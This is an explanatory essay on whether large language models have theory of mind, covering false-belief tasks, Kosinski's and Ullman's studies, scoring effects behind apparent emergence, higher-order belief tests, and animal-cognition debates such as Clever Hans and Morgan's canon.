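# Testing Whether Language-Model Agents Have Theory of Mind

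## What is theory of mind, and what would it mean for a language model to have it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. When a man at a bus stop looks at his watch and then up the road, a bystander infers that he wants the bus and believes it is late. Psychologists have studied the ability in children, autistic people and other animals since the late 1970s. Since 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have also argued about whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have it.

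The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas that hung too high or lay too far outside the cage. A trainer then gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as stepping onto a box, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

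Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had grasped what the person wanted and knew, but they took other explanations seriously. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, which they ruled out by having every object appear in every scene. She might have recognised a familiar sequence, since she had climbed on things in her own cage to reach others, and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the person's place and chosen what she would do, which requires some idea of the person's purpose but not of what the person knows. They acknowledged that they could not decide among the remaining explanations from this first experiment. The argument about language models is much the same, because a model could get a good score in several ways.

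### The Sally-Anne story

Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper saw that a better test would need to involve a false belief. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food. It may expect the other to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering what the other believes. An observer who tracks only reality therefore makes the same predictions as one who tracks beliefs, except when those beliefs are false.

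Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a task on this idea in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a simpler version that became the standard one. Sally, a doll, puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne, another doll, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who answers from her own knowledge says the box. Psychologists call a test a false-belief task if the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. Most children begin to pass at around four. In the 1985 experiment, 23 of the 27 ordinarily developing children passed, as did four of the 20 autistic children.

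Bloom and German distinguished passing the task from having a theory of mind. To pass, a child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the experimenter means where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Yet two-year-olds who want help reaching a toy are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent did not see where it went, which suggests that they already keep track of some of what the parent knows. Failing the task is therefore weak evidence that a child lacks the ability. Bloom and German considered success far more informative, and would have counted it as big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee had passed.

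That last judgement is reasonable for a respondent who doesn't already know the story. But the story very probably appears many times in a language model's training data, since psychologists had written hundreds of articles and chapters about the task by 2000. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies to models two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti formulated in 2020. A task must force the respondent to separate someone else's mental state from its own knowledge of the world, and the researcher must be able to rule out simpler explanations for a right answer, such as association or keyword matching. The Sally-Anne story is designed in a way that meets the first criterion, but whether it meets the second depends on who is taking the test.

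### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training on examples of good answers and on people's ratings makes it respond to questions and instructions. To give a model the Sally-Anne task, a researcher enters the story and the question, then reads the model's continuation or compares the probabilities of "basket" and "box". Programmers don't write in rules about beliefs, so any tracking of beliefs must come from training.

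A language-model agent acts over several steps, with access to tools, memory or other agents. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, runs the outside tools that the model's output calls for, records what has happened and feeds the results back to the model. It repeats these steps until the task is finished. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course, similarly divides an agent into a language model, memory and a decision cycle that governs how the agent uses the model, its memory and its tools.

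The difference matters here for two reasons. First, an agent has to act on what others know, such as by telling a collaborator the one fact they lack, whereas a quiz only requires an answer in words. Second, it is harder to tell which part of an agent its ability comes from. If the harness keeps a file of which participant has seen which message, a correct answer about who knows what may depend more on the file than on the model.

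### What a statistical test can rule out

Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Each trial had two photographs, so an animal that guessed would be right half the time, which makes the chance level 12. The null hypothesis is the assumption a researcher tests, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that Sarah was guessing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are true. A guesser would get 21 or more right about once in 7,200 such experiments, so the p-value is about 0.00014. Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than a significance threshold, customarily 0.05, which they are supposed to fix before they see the data.

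A false positive is concluding that an ability is present when it is absent. A false negative is concluding that it is absent, or failing to detect it, when it is present. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For example, a chimpanzee whose true success rate at picking the right photograph is 75% needs 17 correct choices in 24 trials to get under the 0.05 threshold. It will manage this in about 77% of experiments, which is the test's power, and the other 23% will be false negatives. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, it needs 19 correct choices, and the power drops to about 42%.

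People misread these quantities very often. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same errors in every group, including researchers and people who teach methodology. A common error is to take a p-value of 0.01 to mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A high p-value also does not show that there is no effect.

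Their most relevant warning for theory of mind is that a small p-value does not show which assumption has failed. Sarah's result makes guessing a very poor explanation, but it does not help researchers choose between an ape that understood the actor's purpose and one that recognised a familiar sequence. The threshold limits how often researchers mistake luck for something more, and only if the other assumptions hold. A researcher can correctly reject guessing and still commit a false positive by concluding that the animal has a theory of mind.

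### Same answers or same computation?

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind to a lack of agreement on what having it would mean. They write *A* for an observed action, *M* for the mental state that a person infers from it, and *f* for the mapping from *A* to *M*, so that *f(A) = M*. In the marble story, *A* is roughly that Sally put the marble in the basket and left before Anne touched it, and *M* is that Sally believes it is still there. A language model given the same *A* produces its own inference *M′* by its own mapping *f′*. A researcher can then check whether *M′* equals *M*, which is behaviour-matching, or whether *f′* equals *f*, which is computation-matching.

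Multiplication illustrates the difference between giving the same answers as a person and using the same procedure. A program that looks up products in a stored table answers correctly for every pair of numbers in the table, but it fails on other pairs because it has not learned the procedure that people use to multiply.

When researchers write that a model "has" theory of mind, Hu and colleagues find that they may mean any of three things, each of which includes the one before:

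1. The model gives the answers that people give on tasks about mental states (*M′ = M*).
2. The model gets there by the computation that people use, whatever that turns out to be (*f′ = f*).
3. The model uses the same computation as people, and that computation is specifically theory-like: a model of how mental states produce actions, which the observer runs backwards.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to formalize this inference from actions to mental states. The observer starts with a probability for each mental state, *P(M)*, and an estimate of how likely each action is given that state, *P(A|M)*. The probability of the state given the action, *P(M|A)*, is then proportional to *P(A|M) × P(M)*. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody told Sally the marble is in the box. Suppose also that 95% of the time people go where they believe their marble is, and 5% of the time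 they go to the other place. Sally returns and walks straight to the box. The weight for "she knows" is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the weight for "she doesn't" is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Dividing 0.095 by the sum of the two weights shows that the observer should now be about 68% confident that Sally knows.

Psychologists have not settled whether people do anything like this. Some propose that people simulate the other person using their own decision-making, and others that people go more directly from visible features to mental labels. The second reading therefore has to include "whatever that turns out to be". Hu and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what "the same" would mean when comparing activity spread across a neural network with what may be a description in symbols.

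A hypothetical robot illustrates the gap between answers and computation. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places it before a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer hears of the test and programs a robot with a single rule, to move its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test was never valid for people.

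Neither conclusion follows, because the rule fully explains the robot's success but gives no reason to think that children use the same rule. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who reported early successes by language models, posed the same kind of dilemma. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), he argued that either the existing tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests and perhaps discard them. The robot example shows a third possibility, that a test can be good evidence about four-year-olds, who have few other ways to pass it, but poor evidence about a system that has many.

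The same distinction explains how a positive and a negative study can both be right. Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had found that models fail when small changes to a story, such as making a bag transparent, alter what a character can see. Kosinski's result supports the claim that GPT-4 matches people's answers on standard stories, while Ullman's is evidence that models do not reach those answers as people do. The results conflict only if both sides say "has theory of mind" without specifying which claim they mean.

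This reconciliation is slightly too simple. The study with altered stories also measures answers, just over a wider range of *A*, and its conclusion about *f′* is an inference from where the answers go wrong. That inference can be mistaken, because a respondent may get an altered story wrong for reasons unrelated to minds, such as not working out what transparency implies. Still, the wider the range over which a model's answers are correct, the harder it is to explain them by a lookup table or a one-line rule.

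### Four claims and the word "genuine"

It helps to separate four claims that headlines tend to run together, because each needs its own evidence.

1. *The model scores above chance.* This takes a known chance level, enough test items and a small p-value. It excludes guessing and nothing else.
2. *The model does as well as people.* This takes people who answer the same items. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models beat chance while even GPT-4 was about ten percentage points below people on every task. A gap that fails to reach significance doesn't establish equality either, since a small study can miss a large gap. The researcher has to show that the data exclude any gap big enough to matter.
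3. *The model tracks mental states.* Something in the model has to stand for what Sally believes, change when Sally sees something new, and inform both what the model's output says of her belief and what it predicts she will do. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for a coherent model of this kind, whether or not it resembled the human one. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human judgements on a simple task and failed on a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of actions also fitted poorly with its own inferences about the mental states behind them.
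4. *The model tracks mental states by a human-like computation.* This takes everything that tracking takes, plus an account of how people do it and some way of comparing the two.

These abilities do not form a strict hierarchy in which having one guarantees having those below it. A three-year-old may keep track of what her mother has seen and still do much worse than an adult on a false-belief task.

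"Genuine" theory of mind can mean tracking mental states, or tracking them the way humans do. It cannot sensibly mean scoring above chance or matching people on a test, because the robot does both on the mirror test. Hu and colleagues want evaluations to test for the human computation, partly because nobody will ever write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which tasks a model reliably performs instead of whether it has a mind. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but judging reliability raises the same problem, because whether a model succeeds on unfamiliar cases depends on how it got earlier ones right.

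Saying that a language model has theory of mind could mean that it tracks mental states, or that it does so through a human-like computation. The first seems the fairer standard for a machine. A pocket calculator multiplies differently from a schoolchild, but we still accept that it multiplies. The concern is that a model might work like a lookup table, retrieving stored answers without tracking mental states. The second standard requires comparing the model with a human process that psychologists still dispute.

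## Why was theory of mind said to have emerged, and what did retesting show?

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper online titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The best model he tested, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released three months earlier, solved about 90% of his false-belief tasks, although nobody had set out to give it this ability. Kosinski said it performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

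Kosinski reasoned that people constantly write about what somebody believes, wants or has failed to notice, so a language model trained to predict their next word would do better if it kept track of such things. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a later version of the paper, gives the example "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy". To understand this sentence, a reader has to see that the three people may think or feel differently, and that Akasha may not be happy. In an interview for PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski called language models "models of the human mind".

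This makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. Training reinforces whatever helps a model predict the next word, so it could also reinforce a simple shortcut that predicts nearly as well as theory of mind would.

The word "emerged" also covers two claims. The first is that the ability is a by-product that nobody trained for, and the second is that small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. A by-product can develop gradually, so evidence against the second claim does not refute the first.

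### Ullman's alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which uses two of Kosinski's stories. In the first, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 99% of the time. The second is a version of the Sally-Anne story, in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school.

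Ullman rewrote each story in four ways, each removing the character's reason for the false belief. GPT-3.5 still attributed that belief to the character.

| Story | What Ullman changed | Answer that is now wrong | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is clear plastic | Chocolate | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Bag | A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
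| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | The old place | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | The old place | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The old place | 97% |
| Cat | The question is what Mark thinks, and Mark moved the cat | The old place | 99% |

GPT-3.5 did not fail every test. Kosinski had used a second, indirect prompt for the bag story, "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". With the clear bag, GPT-3.5 completed a version of this correctly, with "popcorn" at 58%. Ullman had first reported that the model wrongly answered "chocolate", but later traced the error to a stray double space in his own text. An answer that changes with a double space is poor evidence that the model is tracking Sam's beliefs, but the episode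 also shows how easily a tester can cause a failure by accident.

The failure in the last row of the table is the hardest to excuse, because that version adds no new objects or physics and only asks about the other man in the room. Ullman suggested that the model had picked up a pattern from many Sally-Anne stories in which people look for an object where it isn't, and applied it to whoever the question named.

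Ullman drew two rules from this. First, researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, partly because people attribute minds so readily, even to the wind. Second, failures on odd cases should outweigh a high average. A machine that multiplies a hundred easy pairs of numbers correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 averages above 99%, yet it is probably using a lookup table. Ullman answered "Probably not" to the question of whether theory of mind had emerged in language models. Natalie Shapira and colleagues used a wider set of tests and also found that models' success on such tasks was fragile.

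Kosinski made three arguments in reply. First, Ullman had picked two tasks out of forty, and a few failures don't show that a model never succeeds, or how often it does. Second, no experiment can prove that an ability is absent. Third, a model might fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, much as poor children once failed an intelligence-test item because they had never heard of a regatta. GPT-3.5, for example, may not have understood what "transparent" implies.

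The third point has some support. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the clear-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's items. But it is debatable whether this excuses the errors. Understanding that people learn about things by seeing them is a large part of theory of mind, and a respondent who needs to be told so is missing something relevant. The missed inference also doesn't explain the errors on the question about Mark.

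The point about swans is weaker, because Ullman was asking how the model reaches its answers, and a single well-chosen failure can be better evidence about that than many successes.

### Forty tasks, sixteen prompts each

Kosinski also rebuilt the study, and the final version has 20 tasks like the popcorn bag and 20 like the cat. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original false-belief stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended that September, so these particular stories could not have been in it.

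Each task consists of eight short stories. For the popcorn bag, the first four are:

- *False belief.* Sam reads the label and does not look inside.
- *Open container.* Sam looks inside, then reads the label.
- *Correct label.* The label says "popcorn".
- *Informed protagonist.* A cousin tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes him.

The last three are true-belief controls, matched stories in which the character's belief is correct. The other four stories are the same with popcorn and chocolate swapped. In the controls for the cat tasks, John watches the move, hears about it from Mark, or comes home after Mark has put the cat back.

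After each story the model completes two sentences, one about the facts ("She can clearly see that it is full of") and one about a character's belief (Sam tells a friend that she has found a bag "full of"). That makes 16 prompts per task and 640 in all. A model solves a task only if all 16 completions are right.

A model is very unlikely to solve a task by guessing under this rule. With two equally likely answers to each of the 16 prompts, it would solve a task with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or one in 65,536, and its chance of solving at least one of the 40 tasks would be about one in 1,600. A more realistic case is a model that understands the story and guesses only about beliefs. It would have to guess eight prompts correctly, so its chance of solving a task would be one in 256, and its chance of solving eight or more of the 40 would be around four in a trillion.

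GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none of the tasks. A GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 5%, two versions of GPT-3.5 solved 20% (eight tasks), and GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with the performance of six-year-olds, using averages from 178 studies of children. The comparison is rough and probably unfair to the models, because the children did not have to give sixteen right answers in a row, as the models did.

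The margins of error in the paper look too narrow. Kosinski gives GPT-4's score as 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84%, which matches a sample of 80 independent tasks. For the 40 tasks in the study, the same formula gives roughly 62% to 88%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is still clear with the wider interval. The evidence that GPT-4 did better on container tasks (90%) than on transfer tasks (60%) is weaker than reported. Kosinski gives a p-value of 0.01, but an exact test comparing 18 out of 20 with 12 out of 20 gives about 0.065.

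A model that follows a fixed habit does no better than guessing. For example, a model that always assumes the character is mistaken gets the false-belief stories right but fails the controls. A slightly longer rule would pass, however. For the bag tasks, it could be "name whatever is on the label, unless the story says that the character looked inside or that somebody told her". This rule gives the right belief in all eight stories without any general notion of what Sam knows, but it fails if the bag is clear plastic. Kosinski considered such patterns unlikely because a model would need different ones for different stories. He is right that the controls make them less likely, but the controls cover only the three ways of learning the truth that he wrote into each set of stories.

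The score of the model behind the original claim fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected flaws that reviewers had found in the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski took as a sign that its answers were robust.

The larger number of prompts per task could by itself explain GPT-3.5's drop from 60% to 20%. Before the controls were added, a task had four prompts, and the model had to answer all of them correctly to solve it. If errors are independent, solving 60% of those tasks corresponds to answering about 88% of individual prompts correctly. At that rate, a model would solve about 13% of tasks with sixteen prompts, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. The controls may therefore have been no harder for it than the original stories, so the drop does not prove that GPT-3.5 had been answering all along as if people are wrong.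 Ullman's altered stories are better evidence of such a habit, because the model gave the wrong answer to them with a probability of 87% or more.

### Did the ability appear suddenly?

A rise from 20% to 75% between two generations of a model looks like a new ability, which machine learning researchers usually call an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs steeply. One of the paper's examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses this definition but adds that the suddenness is disputed.

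The main challenge came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring can turn steady improvement into an apparent leap. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) picks each correct token, a word or piece of a word, with probability *p(N)*, and that this rises smoothly as models grow:

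*p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)*, where *c* is positive and *α* is negative.

If an answer counts only when all *k* of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

*accuracy ≈ p(N)^k*.

With a five-digit answer, raising *p*, the chance of getting each digit right, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 59%. Small models therefore look incapable even when they get each digit right half the time.

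Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. They also made emergence appear by changing the scoring for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks improve steadily with size, but seem to acquire the skill abruptly if the researcher counts a success only when a network gets a whole batch right.

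Kosinski's rule is of the same kind, with *k* = 16. If the prompts were independent, the share of tasks solved would depend on per-prompt accuracy as follows:

| Prompts answered correctly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0015% |
| 75% | 1% |
| 83% | 5% |
| 90.4% | 20% |
| 98.2% | 75% |

Accuracy on single prompts could therefore have risen by less than eight percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A score of zero is also weak evidence about the older models' ability, because a model that answered three in four prompts correctly would solve none of the 40 tasks about two-thirds of the time.

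The prompts are not independent, since a model that misreads a story will tend to miss several of its prompts. The more the errors cluster, the closer the per-prompt jump comes to the full 55 points. Determining how much of the jump came from the scoring would require the per-prompt scores. Even a smooth rise would be a real improvement, since cutting errors from about 10% to 2% matters a good deal to anyone relying on the answers.

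Kosinski's scores are also weak evidence that theory of mind emerges with scale. He lists the GPT-3 model that solved 5% of the tasks and both versions of GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain the improvement across those three models. He lists GPT-4's size as unknown.

In the wider debate over emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring objection, but thought it incomplete because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer to be right throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out genuine jumps, but answered that multiple-choice scoring can also produce a sudden jump, because credit goes from zero to one when the right option becomes more likely than the others.

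In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize the alternative scores. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, it has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues in which knowledge of made-up biographies appeared abruptly even on a smooth measure. However, Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any of them.

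*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its experiments, many copies of the same small network were trained, differing only in their random starting point. On a task such as adding longer numbers than those in training, the copies fell into two clusters, one that had learned to generalise and one that had not. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rises smoothly with network size. But a developer who trains one model of each size sees a jump whenever a model happens to land in a different cluster from the previous one. This is relevant to Kosinski's comparison, which had only one or two models from each generation.

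None of these studies set out to test theory of mind, but they make it unsafe to infer a new mental ability from a steep curve. A smooth curve would not show that the ability is absent, either. David Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should look for evidence that a model's internal workings have reorganised, instead of arguing over curves.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published Kosinski's study in October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The scores are the same as in 2023, but the abstract is more cautious than the 2023 title. It says that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as an unintended by-product of better language skills.

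In a July 2025 letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) invoked Morgan's canon, a rule from the study of animals that one should prefer a simpler psychological explanation of behaviour to a more sophisticated one where possible. They acknowledged that the canon may lack justification, and that refusing to consider simple associative learning is also a mistake. They mainly suspected that developers had explicitly trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, because performance had jumped so suddenly.

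They proposed a test based on the prediction that a model with this sort of training would attribute false beliefs to characters in every story, even one where the container is transparent. They also wanted tasks with radically different patterns from the published ones, rather than old patterns with new names and objects. They thought it premature to credit language models with theory of mind until researchers had ruled out simpler explanations and several kinds of evidence converged.

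The demand for different patterns seems right, and Kosinski's forty tasks do not meet it. The suspicion of explicit training is less convincing. The jump is weak evidence for it, because the sixteen-prompt rule could have turned a modest improvement into most of the jump. The proposed test would not single out explicit training either. Ullman had already run it on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and the model attributed false beliefs to people who could see through clear plastic, but exposure to ordinary Sally-Anne stories would explain that error just as well as explicit training.

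Kosinski does not appear to have replied in print, but his paper contains a partial answer. Exposure to similar stories is central to his argument. He holds that models acquire theory of mind from text about people with mistaken beliefs, and that children too seem to develop it partly through stories and conversation. This is a fair defence against the complaint that models have learned from examples, but it does not address the complaint that they may have learned little more than the form of those examples.

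### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Other researchers moved to harder or broader tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection but struggled to recognise a faux pas. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy et al., 2026) tested nested mental states. For example, "I think that you believe" something is second-order because it involves two mental states. Most adults can follow about five nested states.

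Street and colleagues wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. Each story comes with twenty statements to judge true or false, so chance level is 50%. Ten of the statements are about mental states, from second to sixth order. The other ten are about facts and are similar in length, to control for reading comprehension and memory. More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, and each judged a single statement.

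| Percentage correct | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 54 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Order 3 | 52 | 55 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Order 4 | 57 | 59 | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| Order 5 | 59 | 61 | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| Order 6 | 41 | 57 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All orders | 52 | 59 | 84 | 89 | 90 |

GPT-3.5's performance was indistinguishable from guessing. Google's PaLM beat chance slightly, but it answered "true" 73% of the time when the question ended in "true or false" and 47% when it ended in "false or true". GPT-4's answers did not shift with the wording, and it could not have memorised these stories. Its results are therefore better evidence of theory of mind than a high score on the marble story, although GPT-4, like the people, did somewhat worse on questions about mental states than on questions about facts.

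The paper's own significance test found no reliable difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order, although the abstract claims that GPT-4 exceeds adults there. Each model judged only 14 distinct sixth-order statements, each under four slightly different conditions, so the gap between GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82% amounts to six of 56 judgements. GPT-4 and adults differed significantly only at the fifth order, where adults did better.

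For the human results, Street and colleagues took the majority answer, "true" or "false", for each statement in each condition. The human score of 90% is therefore the accuracy of a majority vote among roughly fifty adults, which is usually higher than the average individual's accuracy. This makes GPT-4's result more impressive than it looks. However, the answer key may be wrong where most participants disagreed with it, as they did on some sixth-order statements.

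Flan-PaLM and PaLM have the same number of parameters and the same initial training, but Google trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM scored 84%, and PaLM scored 59%. Street and colleagues suggest that size creates a potential which this further training brings out. PaLM may also have been more capable than its score showed, and the extra training may mainly have taught Flan-PaLM to answer the question.

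## Why should the burden of proof fall on the claim that the ability is there?

Ullman presumed that language models lack theory of mind until someone shows otherwise, and Kosinski answered that no experiment can prove an ability absent. Both may be right, but that doesn't settle what to believe about a model while the evidence is unclear. Researchers who study animals have argued about this for more than a century, and many of the arguments about language models first appeared in that debate.

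### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, add, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans was working alone. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

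| Task | Right when nobody knew | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Hans also had to see the questioner to answer reliably. When large blinders blocked his view, he got 2 of 35 answers right (6%), compared with 89% when he could see the questioner. Pfungst found the cues by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten made both movements involuntarily.

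A poor control could easily have hidden Hans's reliance on seeing the questioner. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those trials right, but only 24% of the trials in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Counting the doubtful trials as unseen, as von Osten did, would have given Hans a score of about 53% without any view of the questioner.

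A significance test would not have caught the mistake, because Hans wasn't guessing. Pfungst caught it by testing Hans when nobody knew the answer. If Hans had still answered correctly, von Osten's claim would have been much stronger. The case is a good argument for searching hard for unnoticed cues, but a weaker one for presuming that surprising abilities are absent, since we can't tell from one famous mistake how often such claims are wrong.

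Pfungst arguably overreached in the other direction when he concluded, after eight problems with a counting frame, that Hans was "quite unable to count." A horse that has learned to watch a man's head has no need to count, so the failures show only that Hans wasn't counting.

### Morgan's canon

Ten years earlier, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed the canon that Pang and colleagues later invoked against Kosinski. It holds that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. For example, a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose may have first made the movement by accident and then repeated it because the gate opened, without understanding latches.

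In *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (1998), Roger Thomas says psychologists often misrepresent the canon as a preference for simple explanations. Morgan thought it was generally simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as one would explain a person's.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes several rules that go by the name, and proposes a replacement that he calls evidentialism. They give different advice to a researcher whose data fit a higher and a lower explanation equally well:

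| Rule | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Reject the higher explanation, whatever the evidence |
| Conservative | Accept the lower explanation, at least for now |
| Restraining | Withhold belief in the higher explanation until the lower one has been eliminated |
| Evidentialism | Accept neither until the evidence favours one of them |

Following the prohibitive rule, as some behaviourists did in the early twentieth century, means deciding in advance a question that researchers ought to investigate. The conservative rule is more tempting. Someone who follows it and cannot tell whether GPT-4 tracks beliefs or uses a shortcut will conclude that it uses a shortcut. Fitzpatrick objects that this person could stay neutral.

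The conservative rule would be reasonable if the lower explanation were more likely before anyone collected data. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, has asked why it should be. Appealing to simplicity doesn't answer the question, because simplicity can be measured in several ways. Suppose chimpanzees and humans behave alike in some situation. If they share a higher faculty, evolution need only have produced it once, in a common ancestor, whereas a different, lower mechanism in chimpanzees may require two separate evolutionary changes.

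Another defence is that lower faculties are more common in nature. This can be a good reason in a particular case, and Fitzpatrick accepts that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to think about its own thoughts. But the general argument is easy to misuse. If 90% of species in some group can learn by association and 60% have both this ability and a higher one, association is more common than the higher faculty. But the sceptic's hypothesis is that a species has association *alone*, which is true of only 30%.

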